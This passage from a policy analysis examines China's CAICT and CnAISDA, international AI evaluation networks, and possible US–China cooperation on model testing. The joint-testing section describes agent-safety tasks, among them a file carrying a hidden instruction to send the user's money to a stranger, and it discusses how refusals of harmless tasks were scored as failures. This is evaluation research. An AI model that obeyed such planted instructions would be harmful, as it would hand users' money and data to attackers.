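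Accounts of who has signed also differ. Concordia AI counted 22 companies on the commitments' website, the original 17 plus Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. Both could be right if the website kept the original signatories listed whether or not they endorsed the new text. In that case, fewer than 22 companies endorsed the revised version.

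AIIA has continued this work without CnAISDA's name on it. AI Safety in China reported that thirteen companies signed separate commitments on AI agent safety in early February 2026. When an agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China soon afterwards, the alliance focused on the cloud providers that host it, collecting good practices and running security tests.

### Has membership changed CAICT's testing?

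CnAISDA could be a coalition that gives CAICT's testing an international outlet, or a diplomatic label that leaves the testing unchanged. Wei Liang's speech in Paris and Yu's in Shanghai support the first view. CAICT also added a frontier category to its benchmark a year after CnAISDA's launch, so foreign interest in frontier risks might have influenced that decision.

The timing is weak evidence for that influence, because the alliance had already promised to research frontier safety in its December 2024 commitments, two months before CnAISDA's launch. There was also domestic pressure from a technical committee under MIIT, which published plans in March 2025 for standards on interpretability (understanding how a model works inside), risk classification and the safety of agents. The alliance unveiled version 2.0 of the benchmark at its own plenary on 3 February 2026, a week before CAICT's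 release. The results CAICT published in 2025, its first year as a CnAISDA member, covered less than its 2024 framework did.

The "diplomatic label" view fits the evidence on testing better. A joint test under CnAISDA's name would be a good reason to reconsider, and so would CnAISDA presenting foreign institutes with a CAICT result for a named model.

With the commitments, however, CnAISDA gave CAICT a reason to rewrite a domestic pledge for foreign readers. As a result, CAICT added a promise on international exchange and changed the wording of a sentence in translation. In Chinese, the members call self-discipline a key to winning society's trust, while the English version refers to the trust "of the international community."

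## Can Chinese and foreign evaluators work together?

Chinese and foreign evaluators already use some of the same methods and software, and Singapore has tested AI systems with a Chinese research institute. CAICT was not involved in any case where the participants are public. Evaluators are much further from accepting each other's test results, which so far is only a suggestion from the chair of a Chinese standards group.

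The arguments for and against cooperation depend heavily on which kind is at stake.

| Level of cooperation | What it requires | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | A channel, and people who know how to test models | How each side designs its tests |
| Using common software | Almost nothing if the software is public | Nothing about the questions or the models |
| Running joint tests | Agreed tasks, models, settings and marking rules | The tasks, the transcripts and the models' weaknesses |
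| Mutual recognition | Agreed standards, trust in the other tester, and someone with authority to accept the result | Enough about each test for the other side to check it |

### Exchanging methods

The main forum for exchanging methods is the network of safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is still not a member. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

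CAICT loses less by this than it might seem, because the network publishes much of what its members agree on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes their early agreement that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and estimate how uncertain the results are. In 2026 the network finished its first guide to best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how third-party evaluators can choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and get a model to perform at its best, and CAICT could follow it without joining the network.

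Published guidance probably omits the material CAICT could learn most from. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold test data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and what they know about bypassing a model's safeguards. Apart from its work on cyber misuse, CAICT has published almost nothing in these areas.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, made a similar distinction for the US and China. Singer wanted the two governments to begin with testing, for instance by discussing how to organise the teams that attack a model to find its weaknesses. But Singer thought neither side should explain the prompts it uses to extract sensitive information, or share specialist knowledge of fields like biology.

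### Using common software

Sharing software requires even less. AI Frontiers reported that Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, the UK institute's public platform, for its 2025 frontier risk evaluation. The lab needed no agreement with the British. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, noted that the lab's work had moved closer to British and American evaluations in the risks it studied and its methods. Using Inspect may partly explain the similarity in methods, but it doesn't explain the choice of risks. There is no public sign that CAICT uses Inspect.

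Two testers with the same software can still get different results from the same model. In one exercise, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models on cyber tasks. They began with identical settings, including ten attempts at each task, and then varied them. One model became less accurate when testers raised its "temperature", a setting that makes output more random, while the other hardly changed. Testers also found that the models had run into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. To compare scores, a Chinese tester would need to know about the settings and faults as well as have the same software.

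### Running a joint test

The cyber tests were half of the network's third joint exercise, its largest at the time. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the US.

Singapore led the other half, which tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how much work this took:

1. Participants collected 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and rewrote many of them for agents. A question that began "how can I do this" might become "do this for me".
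2. They translated the tasks, and 132 simulated tools for the agents to use, from English into eight languages, including Mandarin.
3. Singapore ran the tasks on two anonymised models, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B).
4. People from the participating institutes marked the transcripts in each language, and two other AI models marked them separately.

An agent passed a malicious task, such as finding a fake passport, only if it refused outright. Other tasks were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent had to avoid the trap, and refusing the whole task counted as a failure. CAICT's 2024 safety score would have counted that refusal as safe, so joint testers would have to agree on how to score such refusals before comparing results.

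| Pass rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average across languages | about 46% | about 23% |
| Lowest language | about 33% | about 14% |
| Highest language | about 57% | about 35% |

In the network's previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, some pass rates reached about 99%. Agents are probably harder to keep safe, though the models and topics also differed between the two exercises. The samples were also small. Each of the 156 tasks was run once per language, so a gap of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

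The participants cared more about the method than the scores, and the marking was difficult. The two judging models gave different marks from the human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. People also disagreed with each other about borderline tasks, such as whether it is always unsafe for an agent to unblock a website. China's government blocks many foreign websites, so CAICT might well answer that question differently from a British tester.

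The network therefore tested agents in Mandarin without a Chinese institute. CAICT could have helped, since it has a very large pool of Chinese-language questions and experience in marking the answers. It wouldn't have had to reveal much, because most of the tasks were public. CAICT has already tested open-source coding models, so it and a foreign institute could run the same public tasks on the same open model and compare results.

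There are two known precedents for direct contact. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and the UK institute has approached Chinese organisations, according to Singer and colleagues. CAICT had no known role in the Singaporean work, but it may have been one of the organisations the UK institute approached, which Singer and colleagues don't name. Singapore looks like the easiest partner for a further test, since it led half of the network's exercise and has already worked with a CnAISDA member.

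### Mutual recognition

Zhou Bowen suggested mutual recognition to TC260's AI safety working group on 31 March 2026, but the idea hasn't visibly gone further. TC260's priorities for the year, published four days later, include agents, safety guardrails and data protection but not the recognition of foreign results, according to AI Safety in China. Fuller plans may still include it, and CAICT would have a say in them through Wei Kai, one of the working group's vice-chairs.

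The working group's leadership could make foreign governments cautious. The other three vice-chairs come from China's cybersecurity emergency team, an information security evaluation centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

It is also unclear what recognition would achieve. For ordinary products, recognition saves an exporter from repeating a test that another country requires. But CAICT's tests are voluntary and CAISI can't license or block a model, so a company has no required test to skip. The Cyberspace Administration's review is compulsory, but it concentrates on politically sensitive content, which the regulator is unlikely to let foreigners judge.

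Recognition might still help a company that wants one credible result for customers in several countries. The best candidate would be a narrow test, such as whether a coding model complies with requests to write malware. Even then, evaluators would have to agree more closely on how to score responses than the network's members did in their joint exercise.

### What stands in the way

Secrecy is the hardest obstacle to joint tests of frontier risks. A good test of whether a model can help to build a weapon contains some knowledge of how to build one, and a record of successful attacks on a model shows attackers how to repeat them. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.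 An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. The US is very unlikely to share the nuclear tests or the cyber benchmark with CAICT.

CAICT's best results on a frontier risk concern cyber misuse, which the Asia Society considers particularly sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. It sees more room for early exchanges on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, since neither China nor the United States wants knowledge of such weapons to spread. Shanghai AI Lab has published tests of those risks, but CAICT has not.

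In March 2025 the US put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with a listed body or transferring technology to it. The list doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers found the boundary of what is allowed unclear for a technical subject like AI and expected a chilling effect. BAAI is the only CnAISDA member that AI Frontiers or Singer and colleagues named as listed, so Americans may find it easier to deal with CAICT directly than with the whole association.

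China also has its own AI export controls. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China* judged that they were "not the end of open weight". If so, foreign institutes can keep downloading and testing Chinese models without permission.

Political content is a serious problem for mutual recognition, but a smaller one for joint tests. A foreign institute could hardly accept an overall safety score that rises when a model avoids subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. It could still compare results on malware or privacy if CAICT reported them separately. Chinese experts, in turn, worry about having to accept American standards. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on evaluation methods and red-teaming, but wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively into" frameworks that the US alone had defined, as reported in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue.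 Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

CAICT's anonymised results are less of an obstacle to joint testing than to recognising each other's results. The network also hid the names of its models from the public, but the institutes that ran the tests knew which models they were testing. Recognising a result is harder under anonymity because nobody can accept it without knowing which model it belongs to.

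### How far to go

Singer and colleagues put less weight on formal structures than on "parallel evolution", in which each country takes up shared technical concerns in its own way. Their best example is the Chinese industry alliance's safety commitments, which resemble the ones that developers made in Seoul but needed no treaty. This approach would suit CAICT, which could adopt foreign methods without asking anyone. But outsiders can't easily check whether the two sides have converged. CAICT's new frontier category, for instance, looks like convergence but has no clear results yet.

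Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led US policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, is much more pessimistic. Before the May 2026 summit, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He expected China to break any agreement that constrained it, and thought the US couldn't verify one. He did see a shared interest in stopping terrorists and other non-state actors from using AI to develop biological weapons, so he accepted a dialogue confined to safety, but he wanted the US to tighten export controls at the same time. He estimated that this could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, which would give China more reason to negotiate limits on both countries.

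McGuire's main evidence about AI talks is the Geneva meeting of May 2024. He recalled that the US sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Singer gave much the same account, though the Asia Society said the American side also relied on generalists. A single meeting is weak evidence, and this one took place before Shanghai AI Lab published its frontier evaluations.

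McGuire's case is also strongest against agreements that would limit what China can build. Exchanging testing methods wouldn't limit what anyone can build, so bad faith would do less damage as long as the testers share only safe material. Singer was more hopeful about talks, but agreed with McGuire on keeping them narrow and refusing to trade chips for safety promises.

The Asia Society doubted that either government, even acting in good faith, was ready to turn talks into lasting cooperation, because neither has a clearly empowered evaluator. CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but its agreements with companies are voluntary. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and officials reportedly told the center in June to pause the publication of its evaluations. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2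 on 8 July, so the pause was either short or partial. The Asia Society listed eight Chinese government and military bodies with a stake in the subject, including MIIT, as well as CnAISDA. Like CAISI, CAICT has testers but no known power to demand a model.

Some experts would rather work through the United Nations. In November 2025 a World Internet Conference group, led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, objected that only a few countries take part in cross-border evaluations of frontier models. AI Safety in China reported that the group wanted a UN-centred system with shared testing tools, early warnings and emergency procedures that could halt a model's deployment. Such a system would include China from the start, but getting the US to join would be difficult, since it called the UN's new scientific panel on AI "a significant overreach". Support in Beijing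 is uncertain too, because the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

### The US–China dialogue in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue but gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported plans for a protocol on best practices. Some Chinese experts hoped for more. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, for example, proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation.

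Chinese and US teams discussed AI alongside their trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

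Bessent made the clearest public statement on evaluation on 10 November. He said the dialogue would include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected this to cover tests of advanced models "before their release", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release is where CAICT has the least visible experience.

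Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement does not cover AI testing. By early December neither government had announced a shared test, a schedule for exchanging methods or a plan for mutual recognition.

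It is also unclear which agencies take part. The Treasury has a leading role on the US side because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Bessent runs. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't cover who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Neither CAISI's nor CAICT's involvement has been publicly confirmed. The Asia Society argued that any serious talks on frontier models would need CAISI. If CAISI joins, Beijing will also need people who test models. CAICT would be an obvious choice because of its parent ministry and its role in standards, but Shanghai AI Lab has more work to show on the risks that Bessent wants to discuss.
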